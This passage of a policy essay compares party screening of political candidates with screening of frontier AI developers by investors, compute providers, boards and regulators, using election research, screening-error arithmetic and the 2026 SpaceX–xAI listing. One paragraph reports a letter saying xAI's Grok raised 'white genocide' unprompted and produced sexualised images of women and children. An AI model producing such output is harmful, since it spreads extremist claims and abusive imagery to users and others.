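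It is also unclear whether the penalty still exists. Hall and Thompson warn that the method needs many years of elections to give a reliable answer, so it is unsuitable for detecting recent change, which they think is likely. *Seeing like a district*, a reanalysis of the original results, adds that such comparisons can estimate what happens to a district when one type of candidate narrowly beats another. These estimates don't show that extreme views lose the party votes, because the two candidates may also differ in other ways. For example, the extremists in the original sample were less likely to be women.

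Donors could also screen out extremists by refusing to fund their campaigns. Meisels used close primaries from 1980 to 2020 to test this and found that extreme and moderate nominees raised similar amounts for the general election, from both individuals and corporate political committees. The committees were more likely to give to moderates, but not by enough to leave extremists short of money.

### New media and new routes to the ballot

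Maria Petrova, Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim tested whether new media help unknown candidates find supporters. They compared donations to candidates for Congress just before and just after the candidates opened a Twitter account, in areas where many people used Twitter and in areas where few did. Over a whole campaign, an account raised donations by roughly 1% to 3% for candidates who had never been elected to Congress, but made almost no difference for those who had.

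This is fairly direct evidence that candidates bypassed parties, since newcomers most need a party's introductions to donors. But the effect is small, and we can't tell from donations whether the newcomers were worse than the politicians they ran against.

*The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied votes instead. Twitter first became popular at the South by Southwest festival in March 2007. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined that month still had more Twitter users years later, although they had voted much like other counties in elections going back to 1924. The researchers used this accidental difference to estimate Twitter's effect on later elections. A 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's share of the vote by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. Twitter also lowered his share in the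 2016 primaries but had no detectable effect on races for Congress.

That seems to contradict the popular idea that Twitter won Trump the nomination. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that moderate voters disliked what they read, either in Trump's own posts or in the far more numerous posts about him, which leaned towards the Democrats. But the study compares counties with many Twitter users to counties with few. That comparison would miss most of the effect of television and newspaper coverage of Trump's tweets, which reached people everywhere, whether or not they used Twitter. The study is good evidence that using Twitter did not itself win people over to Trump, but it doesn't show whether Twitter helped him get the free publicity that made party support less necessary.

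In Europe, the spread of fast mobile internet did help outsiders. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) summarises research on 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies between 2007 and 2018. Governing parties lost votes as 3G networks reached new regions. Populist opposition parties on both the left and the right gained votes, but other opposition parties did not.

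Some of those governing parties probably deserved to lose votes. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2022) found in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* that 3G helped to expose real corruption. After events such as the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their governments as corrupt. So 3G gave voters better grounds for rejecting established parties, as well as helping populists get round them.

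Activist groups offer candidates another way round the party. Brookings' *How activists choose our politicians, long before we vote* describes research by the political scientist Raymond La Raja and the writer Jonathan Rauch, who interviewed party and interest-group officials and surveyed political consultants. They found that independent groups increasingly recruit and support candidates before the primary begins. One consultant complained that it had "become like a clown car". The groups do this especially in safe seats, which party organisations neglect because they are busy with close races.

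Cowburn gives the example of Marie Newman, an Illinois activist who had never held office and who narrowly lost a 2018 primary to Dan Lipinski, a moderate Democratic congressman. Progressive groups took the close result as a sign that Lipinski was vulnerable and gave Newman more help. She spent $641,073 on her second run in 2020, up from $401,480, and won the primary and the seat. Whether she was a worse candidate than Lipinski depends on one's politics. La Raja and Rauch accept that such groups may bring a wider range of people into politics, but expect them to weaken quality control too.

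### Too few presidential elections

The argument for gatekeeping is strongest for presidents, who can do the most damage, but the evidence for them is limited. The fourteen presidential elections from 1972 to 2024 produced 28 major-party nominations. Many went to sitting presidents who faced little opposition, and three went to Trump. With so few cases, researchers cannot separate the effect of weaker screening from the effects of everything else that changed.

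It is unclear how much party insiders screened candidates in the first place. The political scientist Wayne Steger describes them as conditional arbiters, meaning that they can steer a nomination if they unite behind a candidate early, but otherwise voters, donors and the media decide. La Raja and Rauch cite a count by the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who found that insiders in one party or the other had failed to unite in four of six recent presidential cycles. If Steger is right, giving insiders more influence would do little good in a year when they disagree, as Republicans did in 2016.

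The old system's results were also uneven. In *Voters need help*, La Raja and Rauch (2020) want party professionals to regain influence, yet they concede that Harding and Richard Nixon, who both won nominations under the old rules, were poor choices. They also think the nominees from the 1980s on were mostly experienced politicians who might also have won nomination under the old system.

Comparing past nominees with present ones also leaves out people party leaders never considered. In the convention era, those leaders never nominated a woman or a Black candidate for president. Obama was the first Black nominee of a major party, and stricter screening might have kept him out in 2008. The same weakness in party screening helped both Obama and Trump, whichever of them a voter admires or fears.

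### Should party professionals regain their veto?

La Raja and Rauch argue that "two filters are better than one". Voters can judge whether a candidate inspires people and can withstand a long campaign. Politicians who have worked with the candidate know more about judgement, temperament and ability to make deals. Each group can catch mistakes that the other would miss.

They cite research suggesting that voters need the help. By one estimate, only about half of voters in the 2008 Republican primaries chose the candidate closest to their own views. In a study of 53 parties in nine western European countries between 1970 and 1990, parties whose leaders picked the candidates represented their voters better than parties that let more people take part. But the difference was small, and parliamentary candidates in Europe depend on their parties far more than an American presidential candidate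 does.

Most of the reforms they suggest would act before the voting starts:

- The Democrats' superdelegates would get back the first-ballot vote that the party took from them after 2016.
- Members of Congress, governors and party officials would interview the candidates and hold a vote of confidence. Anyone with less than, say, 15% support could lose a place in the televised debates.
- Party committees would publish ratings of each candidate's experience, ethics and ability to work with others.
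- Candidates would need signatures from a certain share of party officials to get on a state's ballot.

Of these, only the signature rule would give officials something like the power Labour MPs had in 2015. The others would mostly inform voters or make it more damaging for a candidate to ignore the party. A celebrity with plenty of free publicity could probably survive a bad rating, and might even boast about it.

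La Raja and Rauch's best example of successful vetting is the 1976 Democratic primary in Florida. The segregationist George Wallace had won the state in 1972, when six opponents divided the rest of the vote. Four years later, party operatives persuaded most of the other candidates to stay out so that Jimmy Carter, a fellow southerner, could run against Wallace without splitting the opposition vote as widely. Carter won, and Wallace's campaign was finished. This shows that insiders could still stop a candidate under the new rules if they agreed on whom to stop.

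Party insiders blocked the man they feared by helping Carter, whom they had barely examined and had not expected to become the nominee, let alone president. Elsewhere in the same paper, La Raja and Rauch use Carter's presidency as an example of the poor results that primaries produce.

The basic democratic objection to party screening is that officials who keep a candidate off the ballot also take a choice away from that candidate's supporters, who may have good reasons to distrust the officials. Insiders can also easily mistake a threat to their careers for a threat to the country. La Raja and Rauch admit that vetting might shut out new ideas and neglected groups. They reply that parties eventually adopt popular causes because they want to win, as the Democrats did with many of Bernie Sanders's ideas after he lost in 2016. This does little for a group that has to wait decades for a party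 to adopt its cause.

They also argue that the public would accept more vetting. La Raja asked a random sample of voters to divide 100 points of influence over nominations among four groups. On average, people gave 43 points to party voters, 21 to independent voters, 19 to party officials and 16 to nonpartisan experts. Only 14% wanted voters to have all the influence. So most Americans seem comfortable with some professional advice, although nearly half of the professionals' share went to experts outside the parties, who would gain little from the proposed reforms. The survey also asked about influence in general, and people might answer differently if officials were about to block a candidate they supported.

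Jewitt and Masket (2019) largely agreed with an earlier article in which Rauch and La Raja made the same case. They objected mainly to the belief, often held alongside it, that a party can never take back power it has given to voters. They had tracked every state party's nomination rules since 1976. In a typical four-year cycle, five to ten state parties switched between primaries and caucuses, which are local meetings that fewer people attend. A similar number changed whether outsiders could vote. Parties restricted participation almost as often as they widened it, and voters did not seem to rebel.

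This is evidence that parties can tighten their rules without a crisis. But the changes affected which voters could take part, and gave party leaders no veto over candidates. The largest tightening came between 2012 and 2016, when nine state Republican parties closed their contests to some voters, and Trump still won the 2016 nomination.

Jewitt and Masket also mention that Republicans in Nevada and several other states cancelled their 2020 contests and promised their delegates to Trump. Whoever controls the party at the time holds its power over nominations, so restoring that power after an outsider has taken over would help the outsider keep out challengers.

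### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows what can happen when nobody stops a candidate until people have voted. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with no major party behind him, won the first round on November 24 with about 23% of the vote, though polls had put him far behind. He had campaigned largely on TikTok, the video platform, and declared no campaign spending.

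The Constitutional Court at first approved the result. Then the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated online campaign for Georgescu, with undeclared funding and signs of foreign involvement. On December 6, two days before the run-off, the court cancelled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already started voting in the run-off. Even Elena Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu, condemned the decision.

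The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in March 2025, and in May Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the presidency with about 54% of the vote. In that narrow sense the screening worked. But the court had thrown out more than nine million votes, most of them for candidates it had not accused of anything, and had given Georgescu's supporters a real grievance. George Simion, another nationalist, won 41% in the first round of the new election, more than he and Georgescu together had won in the cancelled one. Some of those voters may have been protesting against the court, though Simion might have done just as well without the annulment.

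Stopping a candidate earlier can also be controversial. In October 2024 the same court barred Diana Șoșoacă, a far-right member of the European Parliament, from standing, and critics accused it of overstepping its powers. But voting had not begun, so the court did not have to cancel an election to keep her out. If party officials had turned Georgescu away before the campaign, the court would have had no votes for him to consider. By December he had more than two million, and the judges had to decide whether unlawful campaigning had tainted them.

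### Average candidates and rare dangers

Research on Congress gives good reason to doubt that weaker party screening made the average politician more extreme. It also supports the idea that general elections used to screen out some extremists in competitive districts, though less reliably than researchers once thought. It is still unclear whether today's nominees are less competent.

None of these studies can settle whether a dangerous candidate now has a better chance of becoming president. If one candidate in fifty were dangerous, and party leaders used to stop that candidate but no longer do, the average nominee would look almost the same. Party leaders have plausibly become less able to stop such candidates, since Trump won in 2016 against the wishes of most of his party's leaders and Wallace never came close to winning. But this argument rests on very few elections, and on a judgement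 about Trump that many voters do not share.

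## How does screening AI developers differ from screening candidates?

People who worry about frontier AI or presidential primaries tend to fear one dangerous actor more than a slow decline in the average actor. The history of party screening is useful for AI only if the two kinds of screening work alike. They do in some ways, but a party chooses one nominee at one convention, while AI developers deal with many separate gatekeepers, and several developers can reach the frontier at once.

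### What the two kinds of screening share

Party leaders had power because they controlled something scarce, such as delegates or endorsements. Investors and compute providers control money and chips. Such gatekeepers lose power when others start supplying the same thing, as online donors and billionaires did for presidential candidates.

For AI, the closest equivalent may be open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some proposals would make cloud companies check who their AI customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways to regulate AI models in use, cites an argument that capable open-weight models have made this approach partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through one of a few large cloud companies. The argument applies less well to training, because training a new frontier model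 still takes a huge number of chips.

Developers also need chips more than candidates need endorsements. La Raja and Rauch point out that candidates could treat a lack of endorsements as a sign of authenticity. Some voters like candidates whom party leaders reject, but a developer can't build a model without chips.

Gatekeepers in both fields also like to support likely winners. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that parties have to both find popular candidates and keep out demagogues, and write that "there is no escape from this tension". An investor faces a similar temptation when a careless developer is ahead of its rivals. If other investors seem likely to fund the developer anyway, an investor who refuses gives up the profit without preventing the danger.

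### One nominee, several developers

Only one candidate can win a party's nomination, so choosing an acceptable one excludes the rest. Party insiders could therefore also stop someone they feared by helping an opponent, as they did when they cleared the field for Carter against Wallace in Florida in 1976. Funding a careful AI company does much less to stop a careless one. The careful company may hire some of the careless company's staff or buy chips it wanted, but both can still train frontier models.

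Restraint by one developer has the same weakness. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but not its competitors'.

A party must nominate somebody, even if every candidate is weak, whereas AI gatekeepers could in principle refuse every developer, and they might have to refuse several. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. The median score for risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, was 20%. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on having people who can push back against management. A company may be more careful than its documents suggest, but these scores give little reason to think that only one or two developers need watching.

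A nomination contest also ends, whereas a developer that fails to persuade an investor can come back the next year with a more impressive model. If a gatekeeper has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a reckless developer, and judges it independently each year, the developer has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five years.

### No single gate, and no general election

In 1920, a few Republican senators could settle on Harding in a hotel suite because the convention was the only way to the party's nomination, but no similar meeting could decide who builds frontier AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a field in which companies build the models and decide what to do with them, outside evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Investors and cloud companies might well break competition law if they met to agree on a list of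 developers to refuse.

One advantage of having separate gatekeepers is that it would be hard to write a single rule that took away the screening power of investors, boards, compute providers and regulators. Democratic leaders, by contrast, lost control of the delegates through one set of rules, the McGovern–Fraser reforms.

Candidates also have to win a general election, where voters in competitive districts still reject some extremists, but AI developers face no equivalent test. Customers decide which models sell, but they choose mainly on price and usefulness, and much of the harm from a reckless developer could fall on people who aren't its customers.

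### Gatekeepers who earn money from the companies they screen

Party leaders were never neutral, since they wanted jobs and favours for their supporters and a winning nominee could provide them. But if they chose a bad nominee, they had to govern alongside him and defend him to voters. La Raja and Rauch complain that influence over nominations has since moved to billionaires and media figures who have no responsibility for governing.

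AI investors are in a similar position to those billionaires. They share in a developer's profits but can lose only what they invested, however much damage the developer does to other people. Compute providers earn fees from developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A provider with a large share of such contracts would lose a lot of revenue by turning the customer away. Governments aren't fully independent either, since they use the companies' products, collect taxes from the companies and sometimes invest in them.

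Some reformers want the state to license another kind of gatekeeper that developers would pay, independent verification organisations (IVOs). These private bodies would assess developers' safety measures and compete to certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes this and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital when they judged a developer. An insurer would then have good reason to refuse a reckless developer, at least if it could afford to pay for an accident. But a catastrophe might bankrupt the insurer, leaving victims to bear the remaining losses.

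### Who may exclude a company?

In one respect, excluding an AI developer is easier to justify than excluding a candidate. Developers aren't elected, so a cloud company that refuses to deal with OpenAI or xAI takes away no one's vote. Companies in some other industries, such as drug makers and airlines, already need a government's permission to operate.

It is harder to say who should have the power to screen AI developers. Party leaders could at least claim to act for a party that voters were free to leave. Investors, directors and cloud companies can't claim this, although their decisions affect the risks everyone else faces. Even supporters of private oversight see this as a problem. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a version of the IVO plan, accepts that the public has no say in the standards when AI companies govern themselves.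 One of the paper's examples of private regulation, the US brokerage body FINRA, works under a government agency.

Gatekeepers can also refuse a company for bad reasons. A cloud company that builds its own models could turn away a rival and claim caution as the reason, and a government could punish a company it dislikes. MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, complains that the Trump administration declared an AI company a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on constitutional limits. Party officials could abuse their veto too, but voters could often see who was missing from the ballot, whereas few people would notice a new AI company that never got funding.

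### How errors add up

The standard model of screening through several gates comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which compares two ways of choosing projects when everyone who judges them makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one office and then from another. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects separately, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other.

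If each judge approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p². The polyarchy approves it with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p), because the second judge reviews any project the first refuses. When p is 0.5, the hierarchy approves 25% of projects and the polyarchy 75%. The polyarchy approves more good projects and more bad ones.

AI gates in series form a hierarchy, and gates in parallel form a polyarchy. Suppose each gate wrongly passes a reckless developer with probability a, independently of the others. Then k gates in series all pass it with probability aᵏ. The chance that n gates in parallel all refuse it is (1 − a)ⁿ, so at least one passes it with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

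Nobody has measured these error rates for AI gatekeepers, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative. They are based on the assumption that each gate passes 10% of reckless developers and refuses 10% of careful ones.

| Approval needed from | Reckless developers passed | Careful developers refused |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 10% | 10% |
| All of three gates (series) | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two of three gates | 2.8% | 2.8% |
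| Any one of three gates (parallel) | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any one of twenty gates (parallel) | 88% | Almost none |

Three gates in series stop nearly every reckless developer but also refuse more than a quarter of the careful ones. With twenty gates in parallel, such as twenty investors, almost any developer gets through. Requiring any two approvals out of three looks like a good compromise. Sah and Stiglitz extended their model to rules of this kind in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) explains that these rules can require any number of approvals from any number of judges. But a two-out-of-three rule would be hard to apply across investors, boards and compute providers, because each controls something different. A developer with money and a willing board still cannot train a model without chips. The rule would work better inside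 one body, such as a regulator with three expert reviewers.

Real developers face a mixture of the two arrangements. Suppose a reckless developer needs money from any one of twenty investors, compute from any one of five providers, and approval from both its own board and a regulator. If each of these gatekeepers has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it, the developer gets past the investors 88% of the time and past the compute providers 41% of the time. Its chance of passing all four stages is about 0.4%. Without the regulator, its chance is 3.6%. If there is no regulator and the founder controls the board, so that the board approves everything, its chance is 36%. In this example, the board and the regulator reduce the developer's chances the most because a developer rejected by either cannot go to another board or regulator.

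### When is strict screening worth the cost?

Sah and Stiglitz compared screening in series with screening in parallel by looking at where the results differ. With two gatekeepers, the results differ only when one approves a developer and the other refuses it. Series screening then stops the developer, while parallel screening lets it through.

With the error rates in the table, two gates would give a mixed verdict on 18% of careful developers and 18% of reckless ones, so a mixed verdict does not help to tell them apart. If nine developers in ten are careful, stopping all the mixed cases is worthwhile only if a reckless developer does more than nine times as much harm as a careful one does good. Someone who thinks a reckless developer could cause a catastrophe will readily accept that this condition holds, but someone who expects ordinary product failures may not.

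*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) combines the same two considerations, how common bad proposals are and how much harm each error does, into a single ratio. It lists safety reviews and decisions to deploy a system as calling for strict screening. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how rocket launches already work this way: each station answers in turn before a launch, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The rule is practical for NASA partly because a delayed rocket can usually fly later, whereas a start-up that fails to raise money may not survive to try again.

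Gatekeepers may also change their standards when they know that others are checking. Later in their paper, Sah and Stiglitz let each judge choose how strict to be. Judges in the hierarchy set a lower bar than firms in the polyarchy, because each knew the other would also examine the project. If three AI gatekeepers in series relaxed in this way, and each wrongly passed 30% of reckless developers instead of 10%, then 2.7% would get through all three, 27 times as many as at the stricter standard.

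In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a screener can sensibly lower its bar, because fewer good projects are then rejected and a second screener does check the ones that pass. It would be dangerous for an investor to lower its bar because it assumed a regulator would test the AI model, if no regulator had the power to do so.

### When the gates fail together

The low figure for three gates in series assumes that the gatekeepers make mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all three fail at once. The chance that a reckless developer gets through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, up from 0.1%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared cause, so making each gatekeeper more careful when that cause is absent would hardly help.

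Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about technical methods for keeping AI systems safe. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, and using ten is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

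The same advice applies to gatekeepers. Adding a fourth gatekeeper that has the same 10% error rate and also fails when the shared cause is present leaves a reckless developer's chance of passing all of them at about 5.0%. Adding one that passes 30% of reckless developers but is unaffected by the shared cause cuts that chance to about 1.5%. This is a reason to value a gatekeeper with no financial stake in AI, even if it understands the technology less well.

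Gatekeepers can also fail together by relying on the same information. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates that when twelve judges average their scores but their biases have a correlation of 0.9, they remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Most of their random errors still cancel out, so they agree more closely and appear more certain while remaining almost as wrong. Investors, directors and officials who all read the same safety report from a developer could have much the same problem.

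Fear of losing to China could weaken several AI gatekeepers at once, just as an investment boom could. MacCleery suggests another shared cause, the *Citizens United* ruling, which may have damaged both party screening and AI regulation. She argues that it weakened political parties, which helped outsiders such as Trump, and made both parties depend on the same rich donors, who would not tolerate strict AI rules. But her opinion article does not test whether donors did more to prevent regulation than other pressures, such as disagreement in Congress.

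Engineers and security planners have studied the same problem. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure, partly because one fault can defeat them all and partly because each guard may leave the work to the others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three explanations, including the single shared fault. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show only that planners need to think carefully about how many guards to use, and that adding more might still help substantially. The arithmetic for AI supports Bunn's point, since even with the shared cause, three gates let through about half as many reckless developers as one.

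### Several reckless developers

These figures are for one reckless developer. If there are ten, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting past every gate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A screen that stops 95% of reckless developers may therefore be inadequate if one getting through is enough to cause a disaster.

Independence matters here too, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the 5% comes almost entirely from the possibility of a boom that would let all ten developers through at once. Then there is only about a 6% chance that any of them gets through. The average is the same as with independent chances, about one developer for every two groups of ten. Ten separate chances are worse than one shared chance if a single reckless developer could do irreversible damage. The shared chance is worse if the damage grows with the number of reckless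 developers who get through.

The same formula appears in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), a paper about people who act without the agreement of others. In its example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the result affects everyone.

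In their model, each of N actors estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, and each actor has a probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a project with a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

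Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that all the other bidders in an auction thought the item was worth less than the winner did, so the winner may have paid too much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers and warns that the least cautious one may determine the outcome.

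The actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model all want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to make them too cautious as too bold. A reckless developer, by contrast, disregards risks and may profit from doing so, which probably makes a harmful decision more likely than it is in the model. A project in the model also has the same value whoever carries it out, but a careful company might safely release an AI system that a careless one would make dangerous.

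The probabilities also mean different things. In the unilateralist's curse, p is the chance that an actor misjudges a project it can carry out alone, while the 5% is each AI developer's chance of getting past gatekeepers whose help it needs.

The model fits investors better than developers. If twenty well-meaning investors consider the same company, the one that funds it has probably underestimated the danger the most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each actor should demand more evidence as the number of actors grows. In one version of their model, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value to be above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. An investor could treat other investors' refusals as a warning, but would first have to know about them. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, firms can apply a stricter standard to previously rejected projects only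 if somebody labels them as rejected, which costs money.

Gates in series have the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic gatekeeper decides. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as cases of the curse and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the others support.

To reduce both kinds of error, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people defer more to the group, for example by holding a majority vote among everyone able to act. They admit that this rule might have done harm in the past, since dissidents and inventors often achieved things that most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission as an objection to the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may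 have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons. History is an even weaker guide if the action could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

A vote among frontier developers would also leave out most of the people at risk. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three actors able to carry out a project support it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that it might be morally better to ask everyone affected. They also discuss a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A reckless developer might well do the same, and a vote would then stop it only if someone could withhold what it needed to proceed.

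## Will investors refuse to fund a reckless developer?

Most frontier developers have spent more than they earned, so they repeatedly need money from investors. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from about 300 investors and OpenAI more than $180 billion from about 230, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). If nobody would fund a company that depends on investors, it would soon have to stop training frontier models. Google and Meta are harder to stop this way because they can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses.

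### How an investor could screen

Investors can examine a company before funding it, which is called due diligence. They could ask an AI developer which dangerous abilities turned up in tests, who can delay a release, and why safety staff have left. Some clues are public. For example, Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety at Elon Musk's xAI, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that half of the founding team had left by then.

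An investor can also set conditions. It might pay in instalments and hold back the next one until an outside auditor has checked the developer's safeguards. It might ask for a board seat, which would let it see internal records and vote on who runs the company. But an investor needs bargaining power to get such terms, and the sums are now so large that even big funds have little of it. Well-known firms such as Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed hold stakes of as little as 1%, according to Shopifreaks' summary of a New York Times report. To put more money into Anthropic in 2024, Menlo had to gather many small investors into a $750 million fund that it controls.

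Investors can also accept a risk and charge for it. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion, and investors would normally value the company at $500 billion including the new money. They would get 2% of the shares. If the developer's carelessness led them to value it at only $400 billion, they would get 2.5%. The existing owners would give up an extra 0.5% of the company, and the developer would still have the full $10 billion to spend on training.

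The law plays a larger part when a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). In the United States, the company must publish a prospectus that describes its main risks, and buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them. They can also sue the banks that sell the shares, which gives the banks a reason to investigate, much as Kraakman recommends in his theory of gatekeepers. But the banks check whether the prospectus is accurate, and a company that openly describes a dangerous practice has complied with disclosure law.

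### Why refusing rarely pays

An investor can lose only its stake, so it may profit from a gamble that is terrible for everyone else. Suppose a fund is considering investing $1 billion in a reckless developer that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage and going bankrupt. The fund's expected loss from the disaster is $10 million, while the expected damage is $5 billion, 500 times as much. If carelessness gets the developer's models to market sooner and raises the fund's return by two percentage points, the fund gains $20 million, twice its expected loss, and has a financial reason to invest even if it understands the danger.

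Refusing to invest also achieves little if others will invest instead. A company that needs as much money as Anthropic has to raise it from many investors, so in principle investors as a group have more power over it than over a start-up that needs only one. But they would have to refuse in large numbers. Anthropic's backers have invested about $430 million each on average. If one of them had refused, the others could have made up the difference by investing about 0.3% more.

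Early investors can also sell before anything goes wrong. An investor who plans to do that has to consider what the next buyer will pay, but may not care much about what the developer does ten years later.

Large pension funds have a better reason to be careful. They own shares in thousands of companies, many of which would lose value if an AI accident damaged the economy, and they expect to pay pensions decades from now. Several objected when SpaceX went public in June 2026.

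### SpaceX sells its shares, and xAI with them

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and had already absorbed the social network X. Because of the merger, xAI never had to find public buyers for its own shares. Anyone who wanted a stake in SpaceX's rocket business or its Starlink internet service had to buy part of xAI too.

On May 19, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits published a letter warning investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI, according to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO*. The former employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, had founded Guidelight AI Standards, a group that wants to assess AI companies in terms that investors and policymakers can understand. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers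 "nearly across the board".

The letter said that xAI had not published the kind of detailed plan that other developers have for risks such as cyberattacks. It noted that Grok had brought up "white genocide" unprompted and had made sexualised images of women and children. It also cited a Washington Post report that only two or three people were working on safety at xAI in January.

The letter's signatories asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would go on building frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety and governance plan. They did not tell investors to stay away, and they acknowledged some progress, such as a wider agreement to let the government test models before release. They argued mainly on financial grounds that a company with xAI's record might face more lawsuits and tighter regulation, and might have to spend a lot to manage its risks properly. Investors can act on this argument,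 but it covers only the harm that SpaceX would have to pay for.

The next day, SpaceX published its prospectus, which did mention some of these risks. SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce explicit, abusive or misleading material. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had also set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, only some of them related to Grok. The entire reserve was about 0.7% of what SpaceX later raised. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that SpaceX also listed the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York as risks for xAI.

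In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX admitted that it might not find or fix every failure in its AI before it happened. It discussed harm to other people mainly as a cause of lawsuits, fines, lost markets and bad publicity. That is normal for a prospectus, which exists to tell shareholders what they might lose. The cover carried a notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. It also listed 23 banks and brokers that had agreed to sell them.

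Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported a complaint that SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, sent to the SEC on June 16, four days after SpaceX's listing. SOC thought SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. Most of xAI's cofounders had left between February and late March, and Musk had posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The deal had valued xAI at $250 billion, and SOC wanted to know whether SpaceX had checked that it was still worth that much. SOC had asked the SEC in May to review SpaceX's disclosures. It had also warned investors about buying the shares, but it owned none itself and so had no money to withhold.

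### Shareholders with almost no votes

Earlier, on May 13, the pension officials Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) had objected in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* to the control that SpaceX planned to give Musk. They help run public pension funds in New York and California that together hold more than $1 trillion. Based on press reports, they expected Musk to have about 79% of the votes while owning about 42% of the equity. The amended prospectus later put his share of the votes at 82.4%.

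Musk could hold a far larger fraction of SpaceX's votes than of its equity because the company has two classes of shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk and other insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten. Suppose there were only 100 shares, and that Musk held 42 of them and other insiders six, all Class B. Musk would have 420 votes, or 79% of the total, while the other insiders would have 60 and everyone else 52.

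The Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk from his posts. Since he controls their vote, nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Shareholders have to take their disputes to arbitration and cannot bring class actions. They cannot sue the directors on the company's behalf unless they own at least 3% of the shares. *‘It’s crazy’* (Tully, 2026) calculates that such a stake is worth at least $45 billion. The entire public offering was only about 4% of the company.

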